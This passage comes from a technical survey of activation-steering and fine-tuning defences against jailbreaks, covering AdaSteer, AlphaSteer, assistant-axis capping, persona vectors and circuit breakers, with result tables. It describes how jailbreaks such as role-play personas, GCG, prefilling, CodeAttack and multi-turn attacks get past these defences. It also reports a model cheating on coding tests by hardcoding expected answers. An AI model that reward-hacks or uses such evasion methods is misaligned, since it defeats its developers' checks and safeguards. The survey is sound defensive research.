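The rejection direction, d_RD, is the mean of refused harmful requests minus the mean of answered harmful ones, and serves directly as v_RD. The harmfulness direction, d_HD, is the mean of answered harmless requests minus the mean of answered harmful ones, so despite its name it points toward harmless states. For each input, AdaSteer measures the position of the state along both directions, starting from the mean of answered harmful requests, and sets

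λ_r = w_r × (position along d_RD) + b_r,
λ_c = w_c × (position along d_HD) + b_c.

The constants were set by measuring how much steering different requests needed, then tuned on a small set of jailbreaks not used in the final tests. A state further from refusal gets a larger λ_r, and a state that looks more harmless gets a larger λ_c, which counteracts the push toward refusal.

The second measurement is necessary because harmless requests also lie far from refusal. In Llama-3.1 8B, they averaged −41 to −51 along the rejection direction, further from refusal than one type of jailbreak at −26. The harmfulness direction separated the two groups, with all seven types of jailbreak between −13 and −26 and the harmless sets between 6 and 18. The harmless requests therefore received a λ_c of 0.22 to 0.32, and the jailbreaks at most 0.10.

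Despite its name, the second vector, v_HD, lies on the same line as the first, because the paper defines it as the projection of d_HD onto d_RD. AdaSteer therefore only moves states toward or away from refusal, and uses the harmfulness direction to set how far. The results without the second vector show how much it contributes. "Attacks resisted" is the average over seven types of jailbreak. The win rate compares answers to ordinary instructions with the unedited model's answers, and 50 means equal quality.

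| Model and edit | Attacks resisted (%) | Harmless requests answered (%) | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B, no edit | 44.6 | 94.4 | 50.0 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, AdaSteer | 91.9 | 97.9 | 50.0 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, without v_HD | 91.6 | 74.4 | 45.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, no edit | 41.4 | 95.0 | 50.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, AdaSteer | 91.7 | 91.1 | 48.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, without v_HD | 92.9 | 79.6 | 36.4 |
| Gemma-2 9B, no edit | 30.3 | 86.3 | 50.0 |
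| Gemma-2 9B, AdaSteer | 85.9 | 92.8 | 48.3 |
| Gemma-2 9B, without v_HD | 92.1 | 90.2 | 33.1 |

(The paper prints 38.1 for the attacks that the unedited Llama resisted, but its seven scores average 44.6.) Nearly all the protection came from the push toward refusal, and the second coefficient kept that push from impairing responses to harmless requests. Replacing v_HD with a reversed v_RD gave similar protection and somewhat lower win rates, as expected if the two vectors lie on one line and differ only in length.

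Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, instead build the protection of harmless requests into the edit as a constraint. They replace the fixed vector with a matrix Δ that computes the push from the activation itself:

h′ = h + λΔh, with Δh ≈ 0 for benign states and Δh ≈ r for harmful ones,

where r is the refusal vector. The method finds Δ in two steps.

1. It collects benign activations in a matrix H_b and finds the directions in which they have no component, called the null space. A projection P keeps only the part of a state in those directions, so PH_b = 0.
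2. It writes Δ as Δ̃P and fits Δ̃ by least squares so that the projected harmful activations map to r. A penalty on large entries limits overfitting.

Suppose a model's activations have three numbers, and the third is 0 in every benign state and averages 2 in harmful ones. P keeps only the third number, and Δ multiplies r by half of it. Steering then adds r to the harmful state (3, 1, 2) and leaves the benign state (4, 2, 0) unchanged. It would also leave a jailbreak unchanged if the jailbreak were disguised well enough for its third number to be 0.

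The full method has the same structure as this example. Because the regression target is the same r for every harmful request, the solution reduces to Δh = (w·h)r for some vector w. AlphaSteer, like AdaSteer, therefore moves states along a single direction by an amount that depends on the input, but its w must be orthogonal to the directions in which benign states vary.

The null-space constraint protects harmless requests only as far as the benign sample represents them, since a new kind of harmless request may have a component in the directions assumed to be empty. With more samples than dimensions, benign activations usually vary at least slightly in every direction, so there is no exact null space and a developer has to treat the directions with the least variation as empty. Treating more directions as empty makes more of them available for distinguishing harmful requests, but the edit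 then disturbs harmless states more.

*Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) computes a separate steering strength for each token. It achieved better trade-offs than AlphaSteer on three models, with the largest gap on Qwen2.5 7B. In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) tested AdaSteer and AlphaSteer on harmless requests worded like harmful ones and found that neither is fully selective.

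### Protecting refusal while steering something else

A developer who steers for another purpose needs to keep the new behaviour without losing refusals. The simplest way to do this is to change the examples used to build the vector. Xiong and colleagues rebuilt their compliance vector from 50 harmless instructions paired with helpful openings and 50 harmful requests paired with refusals. On Llama-3 8B, attack success on direct requests fell from 36% with the old vector to 5% with the new one, close to the 4% without steering. Under the CoP attack, it fell from 93% to 76%, compared with 73% without steering. The model still refused only 1% of harmless prompts, compared with 2% without steering, a difference of one prompt in 100.

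OPIUM, a 2026 method from Aravindan and colleagues, fits the steering vector in a way that limits its side effects. *STR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes OPIUM as requiring the vector to preserve other behaviour as well as strengthen the target behaviour. It compares OPIUM with methods that learn from the target behaviour alone, and proposes preserving other behaviour under those methods by changing the model instead of the vector.

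Supervised Transcoder Replacement (STR) replaces the MLP at the steered layer with a transcoder, a wider component that is trained to imitate the MLP's output and uses few of its own units at a time. This is meant to give features that share the same numbers in the original layer their own units, so that steering one disturbs the others less. During training, a temporary steering vector is switched on and off, and the loss has three equally weighted parts. With steering on, the model should show the target behaviour, and its next-token probabilities on harmful requests should match the original, unsteered model's. With steering off, its probabilities should match the original's on all the training text. The developer then freezes the transcoder, discards the temporary vector and fits an ordinary steering vector.

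For harmful requests, the middle part steers the model toward whatever the original model would have replied. That is usually a refusal, but STR also preserves any harmful answers the original model already gives. The target is defined by output probabilities, so the internal states can differ from the original ones.

Yu and colleagues steered three models toward corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction or modification, and measured attack success on 1,073 harmful requests from three datasets absent from training. With a vector trained only on corrigibility, STR cut attack success from 42.5% to 14.4% in Gemma-3 4B and from 35.0% to 12.9% in Gemma-3 12B. Corrigibility hardly changed in the 4B model and rose in the 12B model. In Llama-3.1 8B, attack success also fell, and the corrigibility score rose from 74.1% to 84.7%. STR also improved OPIUM's results, more on the Gemma models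 than on Llama, so building protection into the vector had not removed all the side effects. However, STR requires the developer to train a new component, which gives up the main convenience of steering.

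## Keeping a model close to its assistant persona

Chat training teaches a model to play one character, a helpful assistant, but the model can still play many others. Some jailbreaks exploit this by asking it to play a character who would help with a harmful request, and long conversations can unintentionally move it away from the assistant character. Researchers have tried to prevent this by limiting how far the model's activations can drift from those of the assistant, and by suppressing single traits such as sycophancy, either at run time or during fine-tuning.

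### The Assistant Axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, had three open models answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, from reviewer to ghost. The models were Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Another language model judged which answers stayed fully in character, and the researchers averaged the activations over those answers for each role. The axis is a difference in means, computed at every layer:

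v = mean activation of default assistant answers − mean of the role averages.

The assistant therefore lies at the positive end. The axis also roughly matches the direction along which the role averages vary most, with a cosine similarity above 0.71 at the middle layer of each model. Along that direction, roles such as consultant and reviewer are close to the assistant, while ghost and bard are far from it.

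A model's position on the axis partly predicts its behaviour. Lu and colleagues put Qwen in a role for one turn and then asked a harmful question. Distance from the assistant correlated moderately with harmful replies, at about 0.4 to 0.5. But the angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant, and the demon gave more harmful replies. In simulated conversations, models stayed near the assistant end while helping with code or writing, and drifted away from it when users confided emotional troubles or pressed the models about their own nature.

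### A correction with a limit

Activation capping sets a minimum, τ, for an activation's projection on the axis. With v scaled to length 1, the rule is

h′ = h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0).

If the projection h·v is at least τ, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. If it is lower, the rule adds just enough of v to raise it to τ, as Lambert (2026) shows in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Suppose assistant states usually project between 5 and 9, and τ is 5. The table compares capping with deleting the axis and with adding 3 to every state.

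| Projection before | After deletion | After adding 3 | After capping at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | 12 | 9 |
| 6 | 0 | 9 | 6 |
| 2 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| −4 | 0 | −1 | 5 |

Deletion gives every state the same value, which in this case is one that no assistant state has. Addition pushes some ordinary states out of their usual range but does not push the most distant one far enough to enter it. Capping pushes each state only as far as it needs to go to reach the edge of the range that default assistant states occupy.

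Capping fixes only one coordinate, so an angel persona and a demon persona can still differ in every other way after capping. The rule is also nonlinear, so it has to run as extra code.

### The jailbreak test

Lu and colleagues tested capping on Qwen and Llama, but report no capping results for Gemma. They used 1,100 prompts, each pairing a jailbreak that assigned the model a harmful character with a question from one of 44 categories of harm. Without capping, these attacks succeeded 65 to 89% of the time across the three models, compared with 0.5 to 4.5% for the same kinds of question without a jailbreak. To check whether capping made the models less capable, they used four benchmarks: IFEval for following instructions, MMLU-Pro for general knowledge, GSM8K for arithmetic and EQ-Bench for emotional intelligence. They included EQ-Bench because they suspected that capping might weaken a model's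 softer skills.

They varied the threshold and the range of layers, looking for the best trade-off between harmful replies and benchmark scores. Capping had to cover several layers at once to be useful. The best setting covered layers 46 to 53 of Qwen's 64 and layers 56 to 71 of Llama's 80, applied at every token. The threshold was the 25th percentile of projections in the responses used to map the roles, which is also close to the average for assistant responses. (Nearly all of those responses came from role-play prompts, and the assistant lies at the high end of the axis, so the percentiles may run from that end.)

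At this setting, harmful responses fell by nearly 60% with no loss on the benchmarks. Anthropic's *Assistant axis*, a summary of the same work, reports a reduction of roughly 50%. Both figures are relative, so an attack that succeeds 65% of the time would still succeed 26% of the time after a 60% reduction. The researchers chose the setting based on its results on these same jailbreaks and benchmarks, so it would probably do somewhat worse on new ones.

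As a further check, they replayed individual conversations with the same user messages and capping switched on. In one, the unedited Llama had endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind. The capped model identified the messages as signs of serious distress and suggested contact with other people.

Capping probably makes frequent small corrections even in ordinary conversation, although Anthropic describes it as a light intervention that leaves most behaviour alone. The threshold is so close to the assistant's average that many individual assistant states must fall below it. The benchmark scores suggest that these corrections do little harm.

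### Capping against constant addition

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of edit directly. They gave Qwen3.5-27B programming tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so the model could pass only by cheating, for instance by writing the expected answers into the code. They then measured its competence on the original, solvable versions.

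One of their vectors is the difference between activations when the model plans to cheat and when it declines to. It points toward cheating, so its cap is a maximum. They trained a second vector until the steered model favoured sentences that reject cheating. A third represents references to a written list of rules against cheating. For that vector they used a minimum, as Lu and colleagues did, and called it a floor. They applied all the edits to the reasoning tokens at a single layer. Each percentage below comes from 60 runs.

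| Vector and edit | Cheated (%) | Solved original tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 27 | 75 |
| Difference in means, capped at −8 | 3 | 77 |
| Difference in means, capped at −16 | 0 | 73 |
| Difference in means, −2 added | 3 | 72 |
| Difference in means, −6 added | 0 | 77 |
| Trained, capped at −8 | 2 | 63 |
| Trained, 16 added | 0 | 82 |
| Rules, floor at 16.5 | 10 | 73 |
| Rules, 8 added | 3 | 72 |

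Addition did about as well as capping with the first vector and better with the other two. A solve rate of 75% has a 90% confidence interval of 65 to 83%, so most of the differences in competence could be due to chance. The floor may have worked poorly partly because it was applied at only one layer, whereas Lu and colleagues needed several.

In principle, capping should be gentler than constant addition. Meek and colleagues argue that it makes smaller changes at fewer tokens and keeps activations within a range that developers can study. As with ablation, damage should be easiest to see in long outputs, but constant addition caused no clear loss in these runs, which averaged about 80,000 tokens. Either the additions were small enough for the model to tolerate, or 60 runs were too few to detect the damage.

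### A threshold calibrated in English

Capping leaves ordinary states unchanged only if the threshold lies below them, and Lu and colleagues calibrated theirs on English text. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) computed a separate axis for Qwen3-32B in each of 31 languages. Cosine similarity with the English axis ranged from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili. Noise explains little of this, since the axes from two independent runs had a cosine similarity of 0.969 in English and 0.886 in Swahili.

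They then compared the model's average default state in each of 31 languages with the English threshold. Only the English state lay above it. Capping would therefore alter the average default state in the other 30 languages, generally pushing hardest in those with the least text on the web. Although capping is designed to leave ordinary states alone, it would resemble a constant push for a Swahili speaker asking a harmless question.

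Yoo and colleagues measured these distances but did not run the capped model in other languages, so the effect of capping on the quality of its answers in those languages is unknown. They did test plain steering against a role-play jailbreak in nine languages. Steering toward the assistant cut the rate of clearly harmful help from 51% to 23%. At comparable strengths, the English axis did nearly as well as each language's own axis. The difference was significant at only one strength, where it was 1.8 points. The direction seems to transfer better than the threshold, which a developer could set separately for each language.

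### Subtracting a trait, or adding it during training

Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025 to control individual traits. As Lambert describes the method, a language model writes pairs of system prompts from a description of a trait, each with one prompt to bring out the trait and one to suppress it. The persona vector is the difference between the target model's mean activations under the two kinds of prompt. Subtracting it at run time moves the model away from the trait.

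Preventative steering instead adds the trait vector during fine-tuning on data that would otherwise teach the trait, then removes it before deployment. Suppose the original model produces a projection of 1 along the trait direction, and matching the training answers requires 5. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights until they produce 5. If the developer adds 4 during training, the weights can keep producing 1, and the projection returns to 1 when the vector is removed. Adding 6 would lead the weights to produce −1, which is less of the trait than the original model had. Since the vector is absent after deployment, the later layers receive only states that the model's own weights produce.

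*Follow up experiments on preventative steering* (Chen and Arditi, 2025) compared run-time subtraction with preventative steering while teaching 1,000 facts from after the training cutoff to Qwen2.5-7B. Fine-tuning raised the model's accuracy on these facts from 6% to 93%, but also made it hallucinate more. At the strength needed to bring hallucination back to its original level, run-time subtraction left accuracy at 37% and substantially lowered MMLU scores, while preventative steering left accuracy at 79% and preserved MMLU scores.

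Subtracting the tendency to invent may also suppress newly learned facts, because new facts, like inventions, are statements outside the model's original training. This could explain the loss of new facts without general damage, but it doesn't explain the fall in MMLU. Preventative steering also had little effect on MMLU when the researchers applied it to harmless training data. It pushed sycophancy and hallucination below their original levels to nearly zero, as expected if the weights had compensated for the steering.

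Steering away from a trait during training should then strengthen the trait. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes an example from Drake and Eberstadt's experiments on emergent misalignment, where training on narrow harmful data makes a model harmful on unrelated subjects. Subtracting a misalignment vector throughout training on harmful medical data raised broad misalignment from about 24% to 51%, while a random vector of the same size lowered it. The result comes from one 7-billion-parameter model, with one training run per condition, and applies to training that updated all the weights.

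### Side effects on refusal

In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (November 2026), Tang, Murillo and colleagues tested whether models still refuse harmful requests, which MMLU does not measure. They used three models fine-tuned on data that teaches sycophancy or hallucination, and raised the strength of preventative steering from 0 to 3. The table shows the attack success rate on HarmBench at strengths 0 and 3, and how strongly the models still showed the trait at strength 3.

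| Model and trait | Attack success, strength 0 → 3 (%) | Trait expression at 3 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, hallucination | 61.0 → 22.0 | 94.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, hallucination | 72.3 → 4.4 | 77.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, hallucination | 91.2 → 6.3 | 70.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, sycophancy | 8.2 → 11.9 | 27.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, sycophancy | 20 → 14 | 59.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, sycophancy | 48 → 48 | 76.4 |

Steering against hallucination changed refusal far more than hallucination. Most of the drop in attack success came at strengths up to 1.25, where all three models still expressed hallucination at over 96%. Coherence held steady or rose slightly, and MMLU never varied by more than 2.1 points within a sweep, so neither measure would have revealed the change in refusal.

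The change was mostly for the better, probably because of the training data. Without steering (strength 0), models trained on the hallucination data were much easier to attack than those trained on the sycophancy data. Tang and colleagues suggest that the hallucination data weakens refusal and that steering counteracts this. Testing a random vector of the same size would show whether the hallucination vector was needed, or whether adding any vector that large during training would have interfered with learning from the harmful data.

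For sycophancy, results differed across the safety tests. In Qwen2.5-14B, attack success on HarmBench showed no net change, while the score on StrongREJECT, another set of harmful requests, fell from 67% to 61%. Compliance with unsafe prompts from XSTest rose from 42% to 59%. A developer who ran only one of these tests could have concluded that steering made the model safer, less safe or no different.

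Tang and colleagues found preventative steering much less effective against the traits themselves than Chen and Arditi did. This may be because Tang's team steered at one layer instead of every layer, and used data that taught the traits directly. They also tried run-time subtraction, but on the original models, where the traits were already weak. It brought every trait below 6% and kept coherence above 89%, except for hallucination in Llama, where coherence fell to 40%. Because the two methods started from different models, these figures cannot show which one removes a trait with less loss of coherence.

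### Repairing a model after harmful training

Preventative steering requires a developer to know in advance which trait the data will teach. Gulati and Raval (2026), in *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, tried to repair a model after fine-tuning. They fine-tuned Gemma3-4B, which accepts images as well as text, on racially stereotyped answers about photographs of faces. A judge model scored its replies to unrelated images for misalignment from 0 to 100, using the worst of three replies to each prompt. Fine-tuning raised the average score from 1.37 to 70.71.

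The first repair was to subtract, at run time, a multiple of the difference between the fine-tuned and original models' mean activations at one layer on the same prompts. Its best score was 50.36. The second repair was to fine-tune the model again on about 2,000 harmless examples from an unrelated subject, which lowered the score to 40.79.

Because this vector is a difference in means, adding it at a strength of 1 shifts the model's average state to that of the original model. At a strength of 1.1, the misalignment score was still about 55 at both layers tested. The harmful training had changed other layers too, and a constant shift cannot undo changes that depend on the input. A strength of 1.7 gave the best score at layer 20, but at layer 25 the score rose back to 69.09, probably because the replies were losing coherence. Fine-tuning could adjust every layer, which may be why it repaired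 more, even with examples unrelated to the original harm. Gulati and Raval compared the repairs by misalignment alone, so the scores do not show which one preserved more of the model's ordinary ability.

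## Circuit breakers and the orthogonal target

Fine-tuning can also push harmful states away from their original values without specifying new ones. Zou and colleagues did this in 2024 with circuit breakers, which train the model to make each harmful state orthogonal to its original value. They named the procedure Representation Rerouting.

Zou and colleagues wanted to fix a weakness in refusal training. Once a jailbreak gets a model past its initial refusal, the model can still go through the internal states that produce harmful text. Attackers can phrase a request in countless ways, but Zou and colleagues argue that the harmful reply depends on much the same states each time. If so, a developer would need examples of harmful replies but not of attacks. A reply also takes many steps to generate, and the model can break off at any of them.

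### The harmful and retain sets

Training uses two collections of text. Zou and colleagues built the harmful one, which they call the circuit breaker set, by having a language model without safety training write short harmful requests and replies in many categories. They removed examples that closely resembled requests in HarmBench, which they planned to use for testing. The retain set contains ordinary conversations from the UltraChat collection and prompts from XSTest, many of which sound dangerous but are harmless.

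Llama-3-8B already refused most harmful requests, so its training data needed two adjustments. When a harmful reply follows a harmful request, the model may still be in a refusal state as it reads the reply, and training would then disrupt refusal instead of harmful generation. The researchers therefore included harmful replies with the requests removed. They also added refusals to the retain set so that the model would still refuse normally when it could.

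With both adjustments in place, the average attack success rate across six kinds of test was 2.5%. Leaving out the replies shown without their requests raised it to 5.8%. Leaving out the added refusals lowered it to 0.6%, but also lowered the model's MT-Bench score.

### The loss

The procedure runs two copies of the model on the same text. One is the frozen original. The other has small trainable LoRA matrices in every linear layer from layer 0 to layer 20. Write h_old for a token's activation in the original and h_new for its activation in the trained copy, both taken at layers 10 and 20. Each training step works as follows:

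1. On a batch of harmful text, compute the rerouting loss, L_s = ReLU(cos(h_old, h_new)). The ReLU function replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged.
2. On a batch from the retain set, compute the retain loss, L_r = ‖h_old − h_new‖, the ordinary (L2) distance between the two activations.
3. Adjust the LoRA matrices to reduce c_s L_s + c_r L_r.

The two weights change during training. At step t of T,

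c_s = α(1 − t/2T) and c_r = αt/2T.

At the start of training, almost all the weight is on the harmful text. The split is 75 to 25 halfway through and equal at the end. Zou and colleagues set α to 5 for Mistral-7B and 10 for Llama-3-8B, and trained each model for 150 steps with a batch size of 16, which took 20 minutes on one GPU. They applied the rerouting loss to the tokens of both the user's text and the reply.

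The retain loss constrains both the direction and the length of an activation, while the rerouting loss constrains only its direction. The layers above 20 keep their original weights, so they have to process whatever activations the trained layers produce.

### What the loss leaves open

The rerouting loss compares each harmful state only with its own original value. Unlike directional ablation, which removes the same vector from every state, it uses no general direction for harm. Suppose two harmful texts originally produce the states (1, 0) and (0, 1). If training swaps them, each new state is orthogonal to its original value and the loss is zero, but both are still states the model originally used for harmful text. Real harmful states probably have too much in common for such a swap, but the loss does not rule it out.

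Because of the ReLU, the loss is at its minimum whenever the cosine between the original and new states is zero or negative, so the new state does not have to be orthogonal to the original. The state (3, 4) could even move to its opposite, (−3, −4). Half of all possible directions minimize the loss, and the new state's length does not affect it.

An ordinary benign state may still incur a high loss. Marshall and colleagues pointed out that typical activations often lie far from zero, so harmful and benign states can share a large component. Suppose a harmful state is (10, 2) and its benign counterpart is (10, −2). Their cosine is 96/104, or about 0.92, so moving the harmful state exactly onto the benign one would reduce the loss only from 1 to 0.92. To bring the loss to zero, training has to remove the shared 10. If real activations are like this, the loss pushes harmful states out of the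 region that ordinary text occupies.

Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026) similarly write in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* that the method "catapults such representions off the data manifold". They offer this to explain why generation breaks down, but they did not measure the distance from the manifold.

### Results in 2024

Zou and colleagues tested the method on HarmBench with ten kinds of test, including direct requests with no attack. GCG searches for a string of tokens that, added to the request, makes the model comply. In PAIR, another language model keeps rewriting the request. Prefilling starts the model's reply with words of agreement. Two further attacks need access to the model's internals. One optimises the input vectors directly, and the other steers the activations away from refusal. The table shows attack success rates, in percent, before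 and after training for two models that are now of historical interest. The last row gives MT-Bench scores.

| Test | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 57.8 → 4.9 | 12.4 → 1.2 |
| PAIR | 69.5 → 23.3 | 18.7 → 7.5 |
| GCG | 88.7 → 11.2 | 44.5 → 2.5 |
| Prefilling | 95.0 → 4.9 | 84.9 → 3.3 |
| Optimised input vectors | 92.1 → 15.7 | 80.4 → 9.6 |
| Steering against refusal | 73.7 → 6.2 | 91.2 → 8.7 |
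| Average of all ten | 76.7 → 9.8 | 38.1 → 3.8 |
| MT-Bench | 7.60 → 7.53 | 8.05 → 8.00 |

None of these attacks appeared in the training data, although the researchers chose their settings using ready-made attacks from HarmBench's validation set. The drop under prefilling is the best support for their argument. A model trained only to open with a refusal has little protection once an attacker has written the opening, whereas a circuit breaker can still act later in the reply. A version of Mistral trained specifically against GCG resisted that attack slightly better, at 7.8%, but its average over all ten tests was 31.7% and its MT-Bench score was only 6.00.

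Scores on ordinary benchmarks barely changed. The average over six tests of knowledge and reasoning stayed at 65.4 for Mistral and fell from 68.8 to 68.3 for Llama-3. The largest drop was about two points, on HellaSwag, in which a model chooses the most plausible continuation of a passage.

A later comparison, *Beyond Surface Alignment* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), seems to contradict this. It reports that circuit breakers cut Llama-3's GSM8K score from 75.4 to 42.8. However, its MMLU and GSM8K scores for Llama-3 with circuit breakers are identical, to the second decimal place, to those for Mistral with circuit breakers. This is probably a copying error, so the reported drop is not reliable evidence that circuit breakers reduce arithmetic ability.

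Zou and colleagues also applied the method to a model that accepts images and an agent that calls functions. In the image model, LLaVA-NeXT, it reduced the success rate of attacks that alter an image's pixels to induce compliance from 91.0% to 14.3%. In the agent, built on Llama-3, it reduced compliance with harmful requests from 82% to 14% when the researchers forced the reply to begin with the name of a function that would carry out the request. The agent's score on a benchmark of ordinary function calls rose slightly, from 74.8 to 76.0.

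### Where the protection was weaker

When the researchers trained Llama-3 on one category of harm at a time, protection was strongest within that category. Training on broad categories such as illegal activities protected against other kinds of harm better than training on narrow ones such as cybercrime. The choice of category mattered less for Mistral.

The method also depends on harmful text producing similar states no matter how an attacker elicits it. Xie and colleagues tested this with CodeAttack, which disguises a request as a programming task. The attack succeeded 45.7% of the time against Llama-3 with circuit breakers, compared with 87.1% against the original model. Presumably the disguise kept the states different enough from those in the training set. The attack succeeded much less often against Mistral and Gemma 7B, at 15.4% and 9.8%.

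Another of their tests suggests that some of the protection in the circuit-breaker version of Llama-3 still came from ordinary refusal. Deleting the original Llama-3's refusal direction from the circuit-breaker model's activations raised attack success to 48.0%. Attack success was only 1.2% when the deleted direction was computed from the circuit-breaker model itself. If the circuit breakers had caught every harmful reply, deleting the original refusal direction should not have mattered.

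*Breaking Circuit Breakers*, a 2024 post from the research group Confirm Labs, describes two further weaknesses. Most automated attacks search for a prompt that makes the model open with a phrase such as "Sure, here are instructions". The group instead searched for a prompt that made it open with the first step of the instructions, and found the model moderately vulnerable. The group tested this on only one request, so the result doesn't show how often the attack works. It also broke the defence easily by using the model's internal activations to choose the prompt, even when the prompt had to be fluent text. Protection was also much weaker in conversations of several turns. In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) scored 54.2% of automated multi-turn attacks on the Llama-3 version as successful.

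### Random targets instead of an orthogonal one

Zou and colleagues also tried steering harmful states toward random vectors, and compared three versions of this method against the orthogonal target on Llama-3. One version used a single fixed random vector, as in the earlier unlearning method RMU. The other two drew a new random vector at every step, one from a distribution centred on zero and the other with only positive entries.

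| Target on Llama-3 | Average attack success (%) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed random vector | did not converge | – |
| Fresh vector, centred on zero | did not converge | – |
| Fresh vector, all positive | 9.7 | 8.0 |
| Orthogonal to the old state | 2.5 | 8.0 |

It may seem odd that a moving target worked when a fixed one failed. The arithmetic suggests that the moving target was really a fixed one. Scale the state and the target to length 1 and call them u and r. Their squared distance is

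‖u − r‖² = 2 − 2u·r.

Over many steps, the optimiser responds to the average of r. If the random vectors centre on zero, the average is zero and the squared distance averages 2 wherever the state goes, so there is nothing to learn. If every number in r is positive and drawn in the same way, the average is a vector whose entries are all equal, such as (0.5, 0.5, 0.5). Training can then move every harmful state toward that one direction. (Zou and colleagues used the distance rather than its square, which makes little difference to the argument.)

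The experiment leaves open whether a fixed destination can work. The fixed random vector may have failed because its loss also sets a length for the new state, through a multiplier that reportedly needs extensive tuning. On Mistral it did converge. It reduced average attack success to 2.8%, compared with 7.0% for the orthogonal target, but did more damage to general capability, with an MT-Bench score of 7.1 instead of 7.5. Without a comparison at equal attack success, we can't tell which target does less damage for the same reduction in harmful behaviour.

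None of these targets is a safe counterpart. Zou and colleagues suggested two that would have been closer to one, the refusal direction and the embedding of the end-of-text token, but left both to future work. A model produces the end-of-text token when it has finished, so targeting its embedding might have made the model stop.

### What happens when a breaker fires

The researchers gave both versions of Llama-3 the opening of a reply with instructions for making a drug or a bomb, then compared their activations token by token. The activations changed little at layer 5, which is below the layers that the loss covers. From layer 10 upward, the cosine similarity between the old and new activations fell sharply within that opening, before either model generated any text.

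The activations also grew much longer, although the loss does not control their length. The growth was clearest at layer 20 and did not always appear at layer 10. This may be because a layer adds to the residual stream rather than replacing it. Training can lower the cosine by cancelling the old state, but also by adding a much larger vector in a different direction. For example, adding (40, −30) to the old state (3, 4) gives (43, −26), which is ten times as long and has a cosine of only 0.1 with the original. The old state remains, but it makes up a small part of what later layers receive.

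Circuit breakers do not always act so early. When the researchers gave Mistral a prefilled reply that spelled the drug's name with hyphens between the letters, the states changed only after the model had begun writing. They say that a model under attack commonly starts on a harmful answer and then lapses into meaningless text before it reveals anything useful.

### Incoherent text as a safety mechanism

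Letting a model break down in this way is reasonable for several reasons. An attacker who gets past a refusal usually gets a working answer, but setting off a circuit breaker yields nothing usable. A model that can't continue a harmful answer coherently is also harder to persuade. The failure is easy to notice too, and Zou and colleagues propose monitoring the activations for the change, stopping the reply when it occurs, and telling the user that the request seems harmful.

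Given the last argument, the model may not need to break down at all. In a separate experiment, the researchers left the model's states unchanged and trained a small classifier on the same data to detect harmful ones. It checked every token of the reply, and as soon as one looked harmful, the system replaced the reply with a refusal. They set the classifier's threshold so that it interfered with ordinary conversations about as often as circuit breakers did. The table gives the average attack success rate over five of the tests, in percent.

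| Defence | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.6 | 32.6 |
| Linear classifier | 19.0 | 9.0 |
| Small neural network | 14.3 | 6.8 |
| Circuit breakers | 11.2 | 3.1 |

The neural network came fairly close to circuit breakers in protection, and its users would have received a readable refusal. The comparison favors the classifier, because the attackers did not know it was there and did not try to evade it. Still, most of the protection was available without changing the model's states. Harmful states also seem to be detectable without a circuit breaker. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained classifiers on activations from the harmful and retain sets, and these correctly labelled 99.7% of held-out tokens in the original Llama-3 and 99.9% in the circuit-breaker version. Text that an attacker has disguised would be harder to classify in either model.

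Without such a monitor, the user sees the gibberish. Xie and colleagues consider this a serious limitation wherever people need a clear and prompt refusal. A refusal can explain the problem or direct someone in distress to help. Meaningless text looks like a malfunction, and a person with a legitimate question doesn't learn how to rephrase it.

### Circuit breakers on newer models

Assogba and colleagues retrained circuit breakers on four models released after the original experiments began. They extended training to 500 steps because the shorter schedule did not reroute harmful states well enough. Their safety score is 100 minus the average harmfulness of replies to 12 kinds of jailbreak. A judge model rated the fluency of replies to plain harmful requests, and IFEval measured how well the models followed ordinary instructions. All scores run from 0 to 100.

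| Model | Safety | Fluency | IFEval | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 53.9 → 83.2 | 100.0 → 0.9 | 65.7 → 46.3 | 56.8 → 56.5 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 56.2 → 87.4 | 100.0 → 3.3 | 81.1 → 35.0 | 72.3 → 72.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 53.3 → 86.2 | 99.8 → 1.9 | 80.2 → 77.0 | 74.3 → 73.1 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 67.5 → 74.3 | 99.8 → 99.4 | 84.5 → 85.3 | 68.2 → 68.4 |

The collapse in fluency is partly intended, since it concerns only harmful requests. Assogba and colleagues nevertheless count it as a loss of utility, which is the main reason circuit breakers rank so low in their comparison. But these requests contained no jailbreak, and safety-trained models usually refuse such requests in good prose. In three of the four models, circuit breakers evidently turned many working refusals into gibberish. Llama-3.1 stayed fluent but gained little safety, so none of the four combined strong protection with readable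 replies to harmful requests.

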